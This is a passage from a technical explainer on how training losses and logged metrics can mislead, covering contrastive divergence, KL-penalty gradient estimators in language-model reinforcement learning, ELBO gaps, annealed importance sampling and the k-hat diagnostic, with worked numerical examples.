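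Omer and Michaeli also found an exact interpretation of contrastive divergence that doesn't neglect any term. A classifier receives the whole chain, from the training example to the last sample, in either its original or reversed order, and uses the model's own probabilities to predict which order it is. If the chain is reversible, meaning that under the model each move is as frequent as its opposite, the contrastive divergence update is exactly proportional to the gradient of the classifier's loss with the chain held fixed. The chain changes after each update, so the objective is different at every step. This makes the procedure an adversarial game, like the one between the generator and discriminator in a generative adversarial network.

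The classifier's loss can be logged, but it doesn't show whether the model is improving. For a reversible chain, the model's probabilities make both orders equally likely, so the classifier assigns a probability of one half to every chain. Its loss stays at log 2, or 0.693, throughout training, whether the model is good or bad.

### When contrastive divergence provably converges

An update can reach the right answer even if it isn't gradient descent on any function. In *exponential families*, where the energy is a sum of fixed features weighted by the parameters, the negative log-likelihood is bowl-shaped. *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence Algorithm in Exponential Family* (2016) shows that the bias of the contrastive divergence update shrinks as the parameters approach the maximum-likelihood estimate, down to a remainder that depends on the sample size. The slope of the bowl can therefore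 outweigh the bias throughout the descent.

Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025) proved in *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* that the error of contrastive divergence falls at least as fast as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of data points. This rate is the best possible in general. Four times the data is enough to halve the error, whereas under the earlier bound of n^(−1/3) it could require eight times. The new rate holds when each data point is used once; with repeated passes over the data, the proven rate is worse by a small logarithmic factor. If the trainer also averages the parameters over the run and lets the number of chain steps grow with log n, the variance is at most four times the theoretical minimum for large n.

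The assumptions are demanding. The family must contain the true distribution, the parameters must stay in a bounded region, and the chain must mix at a minimum speed everywhere in that region. The number of steps k must also satisfy

$$\alpha^k\,\sigma C<\mu,$$

where μ is the smallest curvature of the bowl, α is between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the chain forgets its starting point, and σC combines the noise in the features with the sensitivity of the distribution to its parameters. If σC is ten times μ, a chain with α = 0.9 needs 22 steps and one with α = 0.99 needs 230. Data with several separate clusters push α towards 1. Glaser and colleagues leave more general energy functions to future work, so deep networks are outside the guarantee. So are restricted Boltzmann machines, since summing out their hidden units leaves an energy that is no longer linear in the parameters.

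### Monitoring without an objective

The most convenient number to log is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between a training example and the point the chain reaches. Hinton (2010), in *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, calls it a very poor measure of progress. The error falls when the model fits better, but it also falls when the chain slows down as the weights grow, because a slow chain ends close to the training example where it started. Hinton advises readers to "use it but don't trust it", though he treats a large, lasting increase as a bad sign.

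A better-founded monitor is the gap between the average free energies of the training and validation data. The *free energy* F(x) is the energy of a data point after summing over the hidden units, so log q(x) = −F(x) − log Z. Because log Z cancels, the gap is a difference in average log-likelihood. Hinton treats a growing gap as a sign of overfitting, but warns that the validation likelihood may still be rising. The gap cannot be used to detect both sets becoming less probable together.

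Detecting that requires Z. Hinton suggests estimating it with annealed importance sampling, which moves samples through a series of distributions, starting from one whose normalizing constant is known and ending at the model's. But Schulz, Müller and Behnke (2010), in *Investigating Convergence of Restricted Boltzmann Machine Learning*, tested this method as a stopping criterion and found that in certain cases it completely failed to detect divergence. Such failures matter because training without extra regularization can improve the likelihood at first and then make it much worse. On a machine with 20 hidden units, the exact sum has only about a million terms, so a trainer can at least track the true likelihood on a small version of the problem.

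### The gradient of an average over the model's own samples

Reinforcement learning of language models has a proper objective. The trainer maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where π is the policy, π_ref is the original model, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. (Trainers also use this divergence as a budget for how far to optimize an imperfect reward.) Errors enter when the code turns the penalty into a gradient.

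Let f(y) be any quantity that depends on both the text y and the parameters. Its average is a sum of π(y)f(y) over texts, and the product rule gives one term for each factor. Since ∇π = π∇log π,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla f(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

The first, or direct, term measures how f changes for texts the model has already written. The second, or sampling, term measures how the average of f changes because the model writes different texts. The full gradient generally needs both terms. Adding f to the loss gives only the direct term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled texts as fixed. Subtracting f from the reward gives only the sampling term, because a policy-gradient method treats rewards as constants and multiplies them by ∇log π.

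Three estimators of the KL divergence are in common use, all popularized by a blog post of John Schulman's. With r = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

$$K_1=-\log r,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad K_3=r-1-\log r.$$

K1 is the plain estimator from the coin example. K2 is never negative but is biased. K3 adds to K1 the term r − 1, which averages to zero, and is both unbiased and never negative. All three require exact probabilities. If a model provides only a bound on its likelihood, the ratios have to be built from bounds.

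In a small example, a policy writes a single token, A or B. It chooses A with probability 0.8, the reference chooses A with probability 0.5, and the only parameter is the policy's logit, log(0.8/0.2). The gradient of log π with respect to the logit is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The log-ratio is 0.470 for A and −0.916 for B, so the KL divergence is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193. Its true gradient is 0.222, which is positive, so a descent step lowers the logit and moves the policy back towards the reference.

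| Estimator and where the code puts it | Average logged value | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.193 | 0 |
| K2 in the loss | 0.172 | 0.222 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.193 | 0.300 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.193 | 0.222 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.193 | −0.078 |

K2 in the loss has the right gradient but logs the wrong value, so a team that uses it can log K1 as well to get an unbiased value. The other four configurations log the right value whether or not their gradient is right. K1 in the loss, for example, adds noise but no penalty on average, because its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero for any policy.

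Putting K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference. K3 is large for tokens that are much more probable under the reference than under the policy, so it is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B. Penalizing B six times as heavily as A makes the policy choose B even less often. The push grows as the policy drifts, and when the probability of A reaches 0.99, the expected gradient is −0.44. Adding K3 to both the loss and the reward gives the correct gradient, 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222.

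People usually choose K3 for its low variance, and at 0.8 its variance is about an eighth of K1's. At 0.99 it is almost a hundred times K1's, because the rare token B then gives K3 a value of 45. Amini and colleagues point out that K3 is not always guaranteed to have lower variance. Their own estimator avoids the problem by computing the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position, instead of using only the sampled token.

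### K3 in the loss penalizes a different divergence

The value 0.300 is the exact gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), with the two distributions swapped. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this holds in general for a single choice and call the effect incidental. They multiply the added term r − 1 by a factor λ. The estimator stays unbiased for every λ, but its gradient in the loss is λ times that of the swapped divergence. In the example, λ = 0, 1 and 2 would give gradients of 0, 0.300 and 0.600, with the same average of 0.193 in the log each time. (Terminology adds to the confusion, because Tang and Munos call the swapped divergence "reverse" while other researchers use that word for the intended one.)

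Both divergences are zero when the policy equals the reference, but they lead to different policies once there is a reward. The intended penalty gives a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β), and the swapped one gives βπ_ref/(c − R), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference is equally likely to write A or B, A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and β = 0.1. The best policy then writes B about once in 22,000 tries under the intended penalty, but about once in 21 under the swapped one.

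With longer texts, many programs compute a KL loss at each token and add up the gradients, which ignores how early tokens affect later divergences. Suppose that after A the policy and the reference agree on the next token, while after B they diverge by 2 nats. The total divergence is 0.193 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.593, and making B less likely reduces it. The true gradient for the first logit is −0.098, but a token-by-token loss gives 0.222, even with K2. Tang and Munos correct this by multiplying each token's gradient by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards.

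This seems to matter more when the policy moves further. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a small divergence, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar training performance for a given KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from it, and K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

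### Four configurations in training runs

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3, each in the loss and in the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers, using penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. All samples came from the current policy.

Of the four configurations, only K1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient, and it trained stably. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight. K1 in the loss adds a term whose gradient averages zero, so it should behave like training with no penalty. It did in some runs, but others became unstable, including Llama's at every weight except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term adds enough noise to disrupt the optimization.

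GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, made it common to put K3 in the loss. This gives a biased gradient, yet training was stable. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because K3 still pulls each token's distribution towards the reference, through the swapped divergence. It therefore restrains the policy, but in a different way from the stated objective. A stable training curve cannot show which penalty the code applies.

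Of the two stable configurations, K1 in the reward gave higher final scores than K3 in the loss. At a weight of 0.05, the relative gain for Qwen averaged 6.21% on two mathematics tests and 19.06% on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama gained more in mathematics (15.94%) than in the sciences (3.65%). In a separate Qwen experiment, K3 in both the loss and the reward also beat K3 in the loss alone, which suggests that the advantage comes from the gradient and not from K1 itself.

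These comparisons use the same β, but the penalty's strength can still differ. In the one-token example, K3 in the loss produces a gradient about a third stronger than the correct one. Both configurations scored better with weaker penalties, so some of the gap between them may come from the gradient's strength rather than its direction. That would help explain why Tang and Munos found similar curves when they compared at equal divergence. The results also don't show that using a penalty is better than using none. When Shah and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, it did best without a penalty.

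### Samples from an older policy

Large training runs often generate text with a copy of the model that is some updates behind. The gradient formula then averages over the wrong distribution, and all four configurations are biased. Suppose the samples come from an old policy that chose A with probability 0.6, while the current policy chooses it with probability 0.8. K1 in the reward now gives 0.350 instead of 0.222, and K3 in the loss gives 0.525. K1 in the loss, which was harmless on average, now gives −0.200. It lowers the probability of outputs sampled from the old policy, which here pushes the current policy further from both the old one and the reference.

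The textbook remedy is to weight each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the single-token example, this restores 0.222. The weights multiply across tokens, so they become erratic for long texts. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more probable under the current policy, the weight is about 21,000. Practical systems use token-level weights or none at all, which leaves some bias.

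Shah and colleagues therefore tested this case empirically. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at three levels of delay, and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at one level. Training was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. K1 in the reward again had the better final scores on the mathematics and science tests. They note that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy can also close the gap between training with and without a penalty.

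### Comparing the gradient with an exact one

A trainer can find most of these errors in an afternoon by running the training code on a model small enough to list every possible output. Shah and colleagues used one with two parameters, a and b. It generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and the probability of a one at each step is σ(a + bc), where σ is the logistic function and c is the number of ones so far. A second copy with different parameters serves as the reference. Ten steps give only 1,024 possible sequences, so a short program can compute the exact KL divergence and its gradient by summing over all of them. They drew 200 batches of 1,000 sequences and compared the average gradient of each configuration with the exact one. Only the configuration with K1 in the reward had a consistently small bias.

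A test of real code should pass these sequences through the same loss function, masking and averaging as the training run. Weighting every possible sequence by its probability removes the sampling noise, so any remaining difference is an error in the code or a constant factor from averaging over tokens. If the code can only handle random samples, the test should be repeated with different numbers of them. Tang and Munos did this with a policy over 100 options. The correct estimator's error kept falling as the number of samples increased, while the incorrect estimators' errors levelled off.

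Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, where the expected gradient of every configuration is zero, so they all pass the test. Errors are still small near the reference. With A at 0.55 instead of 0.8, the correct gradient is 0.0497 and K3 in the loss gives 0.0500. The test policy should therefore be well away from the reference. The sequences should have at least two tokens, because the token-by-token loss that failed above would pass a one-token test. If the training run uses old samples, the test should also use them.

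Programmers often check a gradient by changing a parameter slightly, recomputing the loss and dividing the change in the loss by the change in the parameter. If they keep the sampled texts fixed, this check gives false assurance, because it reproduces only the direct term and so agrees perfectly with the faulty gradient from using K1 in the loss. They need to compare the gradient with the change in the enumerated KL divergence, recomputed with the new probabilities each time the parameter changes.

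Contrastive divergence needs a different test, because its update will not equal the exact likelihood gradient even when the code is correct. On a small model, the trainer can check whether the update and the gradient point in broadly the same direction, and whether the exact likelihood keeps rising over a whole run. For a KL penalty, a mismatch may be deliberate, as when a team prefers the divergence with its arguments swapped, but the team should then log that divergence too. If the mismatch was accidental, changing the settings may be enough to fix it. Shah and colleagues list the settings that put K1 in the reward for VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, three common training libraries.

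## Maximizing a lower bound on the likelihood and measuring its gap

Some models explain each data point x with *hidden variables* z, which are unobserved quantities. In a model of handwritten digits, z might record which digit the writer meant and how far the writing slants. The probability of an image is then a sum or integral over all possible values of z, which is usually intractable, so trainers maximize the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead. The gradient used in training is the gradient of the ELBO value in the training log, so the gradient tests for KL penalties would find no error. But the log doesn't show how far that value lies below the log-likelihood.

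### Where the gap comes from

The model consists of a *prior* p(z), which gives the probability of each hidden value z before anyone sees the data, and a rule p(x|z) for producing data x from z. Once x is known, the correct probabilities for z form the *posterior*, p(z|x) = p(x,z)/p(x). The trainer cannot compute p(x), and so uses an approximate posterior q(z) instead. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016) describes the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network outputs q for each x, a decoder network provides p(x|z), and training adjusts both together.

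Rearranging the definition of the posterior gives p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x), which holds for every z. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q(z), and averaging over q gives

$$\log p(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p(x,z)}{q(z)}\right]}_{\text{ELBO}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. The gap is exactly the divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one. (The loss of a diffusion model can also be written as a weighted bound of this type.)

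Suppose z has two equally likely values, and the observed data point has probability 0.1 under one and 0.3 under the other. Its total probability is 0.2, so the log-likelihood is −1.609. The true posterior probabilities of the two values are 0.25 and 0.75. If the encoder instead assigns 0.5 to each, the ELBO is the average of log 0.1 and log 0.3, which is −1.753. The gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is then 0.144.

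Suppose a training step then changes both data probabilities to 0.18. The ELBO rises by 0.038 nats to −1.715, which the log shows as a gain. But the log-likelihood falls by 0.105 nats, also to −1.715, because the data point's probability has dropped from 0.20 to 0.18. The gap closed because the data probability no longer depends on the hidden variable. This makes the posterior the same as the prior, so the encoder's unchanged output of 0.5 and 0.5 is now correct. Training on the ELBO therefore favours models whose posteriors the encoder can represent, even if their likelihood is somewhat lower.

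A trainer can get a first idea of the gap by freezing the decoder and prior and training the encoder further on the same data points. This leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, so the gap must have been at least as large as any rise in the ELBO. In the example, moving q to 0.25 and 0.75 raises the ELBO by 0.144, which is the whole gap. If the ELBO doesn't rise, there may still be a gap that the encoder can't close because it can't represent a better q.

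### Equal bounds and unused hidden variables

The ELBO can also be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[\log p(x|z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is higher when the decoder can reconstruct x from z. The second, often called the *rate*, penalizes the encoder's distribution over z for departing from the prior. *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi et al., 2018) showed that models with the same ELBO can have very different values for these two terms.

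Two models can have the same likelihood and the same ELBO even though the latent variable z records the data completely in one and carries no information about it in the other. Suppose the data is a fair coin flip and the prior on z is a fair bit. In the first model, the encoder copies the flip into z and the decoder copies it back. Reconstruction is perfect, the rate is log 2 ≈ 0.693, and the ELBO is −0.693. In the second model, the encoder always returns the prior, and the decoder ignores z and gives heads and tails probability 0.5 each. The rate is zero, the reconstruction term is −0.693, and the ELBO is again −0.693. Both models have the correct distribution over flips, and the ELBO equals the log-likelihood in both, so even a perfect measurement of the likelihood would not distinguish them.

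The second outcome is *posterior collapse*. It is a particular risk with powerful decoders, such as those that predict each pixel from the pixels before it, because they can model the data well without z, with a rate of zero. In the coin example, collapse does no harm if the goal is only a good density, but it makes z useless for search, compression or classification.

As a remedy, Alemi and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate by a weight below one during training. The weighted sum is no longer the ELBO, so a team that does this should also log each unweighted term separately. A rate close to zero on every data point proves collapse. A high rate is weaker evidence that the decoder uses z, since the encoder can put information into z that the decoder doesn't use. A team can test the decoder by giving it the z of a different data point and checking whether log p(x|z) falls. In the coin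 example, the first decoder would assign zero probability to the true result about half the time, and the second would be unaffected.

### More samples give a tighter bound and a weaker signal for the encoder

The cheapest way to shrink the gap is to draw several hidden values from q and average their weights before taking the logarithm. With K draws, the *importance-weighted bound* is

$$L_K=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p(x,z_k)}{q(z_k)}\right].$$

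L₁ is the ELBO, and L_K rises towards the log-likelihood as K grows. In the example with data probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, each weight is either 0.1 or 0.3. Two draws give a bound of −1.681, which is half as far from the log-likelihood as the ELBO is, and ten draws give −1.622.

The bound converges this quickly only if q is already close to the posterior. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence from the true posterior to the approximate one. A divergence of 10 nats requires about 22,000 draws, and 20 nats requires nearly half a billion. Wu and colleagues compared the importance-weighted bound with a more accurate estimate on models of handwritten digits and found the bound reasonably accurate but misleading in some cases.

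*Tighter Variational Bounds Are Not Necessarily Better* (Rainforth et al., 2018) describes a drawback of using L_K as the training objective. As K grows, the bound approaches the log-likelihood whatever the encoder does, so the encoder has less influence on it. In the example, a perfect encoder would raise the ELBO by 0.144 nats but the ten-draw bound by only 0.013. The useful part of the encoder's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/K, while the random sampling noise shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K. With the standard gradient estimator, the signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls as 1/√K, so it is a tenth as large with 100 draws as with one.

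The decoder's signal-to-noise ratio improves with K, so the best K differs between the two networks. One remedy that Rainforth and colleagues tested trains the decoder on the tight bound and the encoder on an average of several looser ones. L_K can still be used as a monitor. A team can train on the ELBO and report L_K with thousands of draws, as long as it states K, because bounds computed with different K are not comparable between models.

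### Annealed importance sampling

When q is a poor match, drawing more samples from it is a slow way to find the values of z that matter. *Annealed importance sampling*, the method Hinton suggested for estimating Z, moves towards them in stages. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, set out the procedure. The program draws z from the prior and takes it through a series of distributions proportional to

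$$p(z)\,p(x|z)^{\beta},$$

with β rising from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. At each increase in β, the program multiplies a running weight by p(x|z) raised to the power of that increase. It then moves z by a few Markov chain steps designed for the new distribution. The final weight is an unbiased estimate of p(x), however crude the steps.

An unbiased estimator can be far too low almost every time if rare, enormous values raise its average. Grosse and colleagues therefore work with the logarithm of the estimate, which is too low on average and exceeds the true log-likelihood by b nats or more with a probability below e^(−b). The chance of overestimating by five nats or more is less than 0.7%. There is no similar limit on how far the estimate can fall short. Using more intermediate distributions brings it closer to the true value but increases computation proportionally.

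The error reverses for energy-based models, where underestimating Z makes the likelihood look too high. A badly tuned sampler will therefore make a variational autoencoder look worse than it is and a restricted Boltzmann machine look better.

### Enclosing the true value from both sides

If someone supplies an exact draw from the posterior, the program can run the stages in reverse, from the posterior back to the prior. That gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(x), and hence a value for log p(x) that is too high on average. Running both directions is *bidirectional Monte Carlo*. In the two-value example, if the Markov chain moves perfectly at each stage, the average results of single runs are:

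| Number of equal steps in β | Forward (too low) | Reverse (too high) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.753 | −1.479 | 0.275 |
| 2 | −1.680 | −1.542 | 0.137 |
| 10 | −1.623 | −1.596 | 0.027 |
| 100 | −1.611 | −1.608 | 0.003 |

The true value, −1.609, lies inside every interval. With one step, the forward estimate equals the ELBO because the example's encoder returns the prior. Grosse and colleagues suggest that if the two estimates agree to within about one nat, the result is very unlikely to be wrong by more than a few nats.

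The method works only on simulated data because it requires an exact posterior draw. To simulate, the program draws z from the prior and then x from p(x|z), so that z is an exact draw from the posterior for that x. For a real photograph, no such z exists, and an approximate draw is not enough. If a sampler for the example only ever found the first hidden value, the one-step reverse estimate would be log 0.1, or −2.303, which is below the true value when it should be above it. Grosse and colleagues explain that upper bounds are harder in general because one has to show that no other hidden values account for the data, whereas finding some of them is enough for a lower bound.

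The method tests the estimator without directly checking the score on real data. A team runs the estimator on images generated by its own model, confirms that the forward estimates are accurate there, and then applies the same forward procedure to real images. Grosse and colleagues say that accuracy on simulated images roughly indicates accuracy on real ones but doesn't guarantee it. This is most worrying when a model fits badly, because its samples then look least like the real data. The alternatives are still weaker. Bugs can make an estimate badly wrong without any visible sign, and Grosse and colleagues report that very different algorithms have sometimes agreed closely on a value that was far from the truth.

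Wu and colleagues applied this procedure to variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and moment matching networks, all trained on handwritten digits. Each annealed estimate used 16 chains and 10,000 intermediate distributions. They checked the accuracy of the estimates for each model on 1,000 simulated images. They gave all the models the same kind of Gaussian noise with fixed variance, because GANs produce points without any noise and so have no well-defined density.

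Their results show that a weaker estimator can miss large differences between models. The usual estimator for GANs, which places a small Gaussian around each of many generated samples, rated the three types of model about equally. Annealed importance sampling put the variational autoencoders several hundred nats ahead. Three GANs whose digits looked much alike had log-likelihoods of 329, 544 and 626. The absolute values depend on the assumed noise, so likelihoods computed under different noise models are not comparable. A variational autoencoder that learned a separate noise level for each pixel reached at least 2,200 nats, partly because pixels near the border are almost always black.

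### The k-hat diagnostic

Bidirectional Monte Carlo can't be used to tell whether q is good for a particular real data set. Statisticians often need to know this, because in Bayesian statistics z usually contains the quantities of interest, such as the effect of a treatment. The ELBO doesn't help, since nobody knows what value it would have for a perfect fit. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) calls it "next to useless" for this purpose and proposes a check that takes about as much computation as an importance-weighted bound.

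The program draws S hidden values from q and computes the ratio p(x,z)/q(z) for each. If q misses places where the posterior has substantial probability, a few draws will have very large ratios. The program then fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios, about 190 of them when S is 4,000. The fit gives k̂, an estimate of the tail's shape k. When k is positive, the ratios have finite moments only up to order 1/k, so their variance is infinite if k exceeds 0.5. The diagnostic doesn't require the unknown p(x), because p(x) multiplies every ratio by the same factor and doesn't change the tail's shape.

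Yao and colleagues treat a value below 0.5 as a sign that q is close enough to the true posterior. They consider q imperfect but useful between 0.5 and 0.7, and above 0.7 they advise changing the approximation or switching to a Markov chain sampler. For any value below 0.7, they recommend correcting the results by reweighting the draws, after replacing the largest ratios with smoother values from the fitted tail.

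Vehtari and colleagues later called the 0.5 limit "unnecessarily stringent" for smoothed weights. Their rule is to accept k̂ below

$$\min\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}S},\;0.7\right).$$

The limit on k is 0.5 for 100 draws, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 for anything above about 2,000. It comes from an estimate that a reliable result needs at least 10^(1/(1−k)) draws, which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, and ten billion at 0.9. At k = 0.7, halving the error takes about ten times as many draws.

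### Poor approximations that pass and useful ones that fail

A Gaussian example shows how inaccurate q can be within these limits. If the true posterior is Gaussian and q is a narrower Gaussian with the same centre, k equals one minus the ratio of q's variance to the posterior's. When q has only 30% of the true variance, k is therefore exactly 0.7, although q's standard deviation is 45% too small. If q is too wide, no importance ratio can be very large, and k is negative even when the standard deviation is ten times too big. The diagnostic measures whether reweighting can correct q, which it can in both cases given enough draws. It is much less informative about how accurate q is without reweighting.

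Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2020), in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, found the same thing in a regression with two strongly correlated coefficients. Their approximation treated the coefficients as independent, and they fitted it by minimizing an upper bound on the log-likelihood, which discourages q from being too narrow. k̂ was 0.34, which passes comfortably, but the error in the covariance was 0.72, compared with 0.93 for the covariance itself. Reweighting cut the error to 0.11. On a standard problem about coaching effects in eight schools, giving q heavier tails lowered k̂ from 0.55 to 0.40, but it made the unweighted approximation worse and the reweighted one mostly better.

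Training on the ELBO makes very wide approximations unlikely, because the KL divergence it minimizes penalizes them heavily. But Huggins and colleagues prove that a small gap does not guarantee that the numbers a statistician reports are accurate. For a heavy-tailed posterior and a Gaussian q, the gap can stay below 0.12 nats while the true variance is any multiple of the approximate one.

Huggins and colleagues propose using the ELBO together with an upper bound. The upper bound from their regression experiment, called the CUBO, is half the logarithm of the average squared weight, and computing it requires no draws from the posterior. In the example with data probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, the true log-likelihood of −1.609 lies between the ELBO of −1.753 and the CUBO of −1.498. They use the distance between the bounds and the spread of q to derive a limit on the errors in the means and standard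 deviations.

This works on real data, but the average squared weight has to be estimated from samples, and a sample that misses the largest weights gives an "upper" bound that is too low. Huggins and colleagues therefore trust the bound only when k̂ is at most 0.7. The resulting limits can also be very loose. In one of the eight-schools fits, where the overall scale of the problem is about 10, the guaranteed limit was 15 and the actual error in the means was 0.14.

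Failures in the other direction come mostly from problems with many hidden variables, where small errors add up. Suppose z has 1,000 independent Gaussian components and q gives each one 80% of its true variance, which makes each standard deviation only 11% too small. The divergence from the true posterior to q is then about 13 nats, and reweighting would take about 680,000 draws. With a few thousand draws, k̂ should be far above 0.7. That correctly indicates that q does not match the joint distribution well, but it is a poor guide for someone who needs only the average of one component. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that k̂ will most likely indicate failure in cases where q still gives good point estimates.

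In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN*, Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues (2024) fitted a 28-parameter model to each of 157 real supernovae, mainly to estimate their distances. They compared the approximate distances with those from a Markov chain sampler that took about ten times as long. The diagnostic k̂ showed no apparent relation to the difference between the two sets of distances, and they concluded that it was not effective for judging the distance estimates.

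They learned more from simulation-based calibration, which Yao and colleagues had adapted for this use. The analyst draws true parameter values from the prior, simulates a data set from each, fits the approximation, and records what fraction of the approximation's draws lies below the true value. If the approximation's central estimate is unbiased, these fractions are distributed symmetrically around one half. Across 1,000 simulated supernovae, the distance estimates passed this check, but the approximation slightly overestimated the amount of dust dimming the light. A simpler approximation, a Gaussian centred on the most probable values, was biased for all three parameters tested. Like bidirectional Monte Carlo, the check depends on simulated data. It also measures average behaviour, so an approximation that passes may still fit a particular real data set poorly.

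A single k̂ also doesn't show which hidden variables q approximates poorly. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (Gunawan, Nott and Kohn, 2025) presents a method for finding them in models where each group of observations has its own hidden variables. The method builds q as a mixture of Gaussians, adding one component at a time, because a single Gaussian cannot represent a posterior with several peaks or heavy tails. For each new component, it identifies the hidden variables that the current q approximates poorly and adjusts the fit only for those variables.

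## Using a bound in place of a likelihood in reinforcement learning

A *masked diffusion language model* starts with every token of the output masked. It predicts the hidden tokens from the prompt and the visible ones, reveals some of them, and repeats until nothing is hidden. Training masks a random share of the tokens in finished texts and scores the network's predictions of them. The model can reveal several tokens per step, so it can be faster than an autoregressive model. But it can produce the same text by revealing the tokens in many different orders, and the text's total probability is a sum over all of them.

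Suppose the output is AA and the model reveals one token at a time in random order. Let b be the probability that the network gives to A in the first position when both positions are masked, and a the probability when the second already shows A. Let d and c be the corresponding probabilities for the second position. Then

$$\pi(\mathrm{AA})=\tfrac12\,b\,c+\tfrac12\,d\,a.$$

An output of 256 tokens can be generated in about 10⁵⁰⁷ orders. The order is a hidden variable, and there are too many orders to sum over, so trainers replace the exact log-likelihood with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which here is the text's log-probability averaged over orders. They estimate it by masking the text at random a few times.

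With b = 0.2, c = d = 0.5 and a = 0.6, the two orders give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. These are the same numbers as in the hidden-variable example in the preceding section, so the gap is again 0.144 nats. The gap would be zero if both orders gave the same probability, as they would if all the network's predictions came from one consistent distribution over texts.

### Pushing down on a lower bound

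Training a model on data raises the ELBO of every example, and because the ELBO is a lower bound, this raises the minimum that the example's log-likelihood can be. Reinforcement learning also has to make bad outputs less likely. The program samples several answers to a prompt and computes each answer's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then raises the log-probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative advantage.

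An update can lower the ELBO of an output while raising its probability. Suppose both orders give AA a probability of 0.18, and an update changes them to 0.1 and 0.3. The ELBO falls by 0.038 nats, but the probability of AA rises from 0.18 to 0.20. If the update changes them to 0.001 and 0.4 instead, the ELBO falls by 2.2 nats and the probability still rises to 0.20. Someone reading the ELBO in the training log would think the update had strongly discouraged AA, when AA had become more common.

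The reverse update distorts the ratios of new to old probability that correct for samples from an older policy. If G is the gap, then

$$\frac{e^{\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{new}}}}{e^{\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{old}}}}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\;e^{\,G_{\mathrm{old}}-G_{\mathrm{new}}}.$$

When the probabilities under the two orders change from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.18 each, the true ratio is 0.90 but the ELBO ratio is 1.04. Dividing one lower bound by another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true ratio. The error can be much larger over a long text, since the ratio is inflated about 148 times if the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood shrinks by 5 nats.

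An obvious fix is to shift the rewards until none is negative, so that training only ever raises the ELBO. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three output lengths, the better of two versions solved 31.6% of Countdown puzzles, against 69.9% for the paper's own method. Ignoring the bad outputs altogether gave 45.5%. The model evidently learns a good deal from its failures, so the trainer needs a sound way to lower the likelihood of bad outputs.

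### An upper bound for outputs to be discouraged

SPG, short for sandwiched policy gradient, raises the ELBO of good outputs and lowers an upper bound for bad ones. If w is the importance weight p(x,z)/q(z) and β is at least 1, then

$$\log p(x)\le\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[w^{\beta}\big].$$

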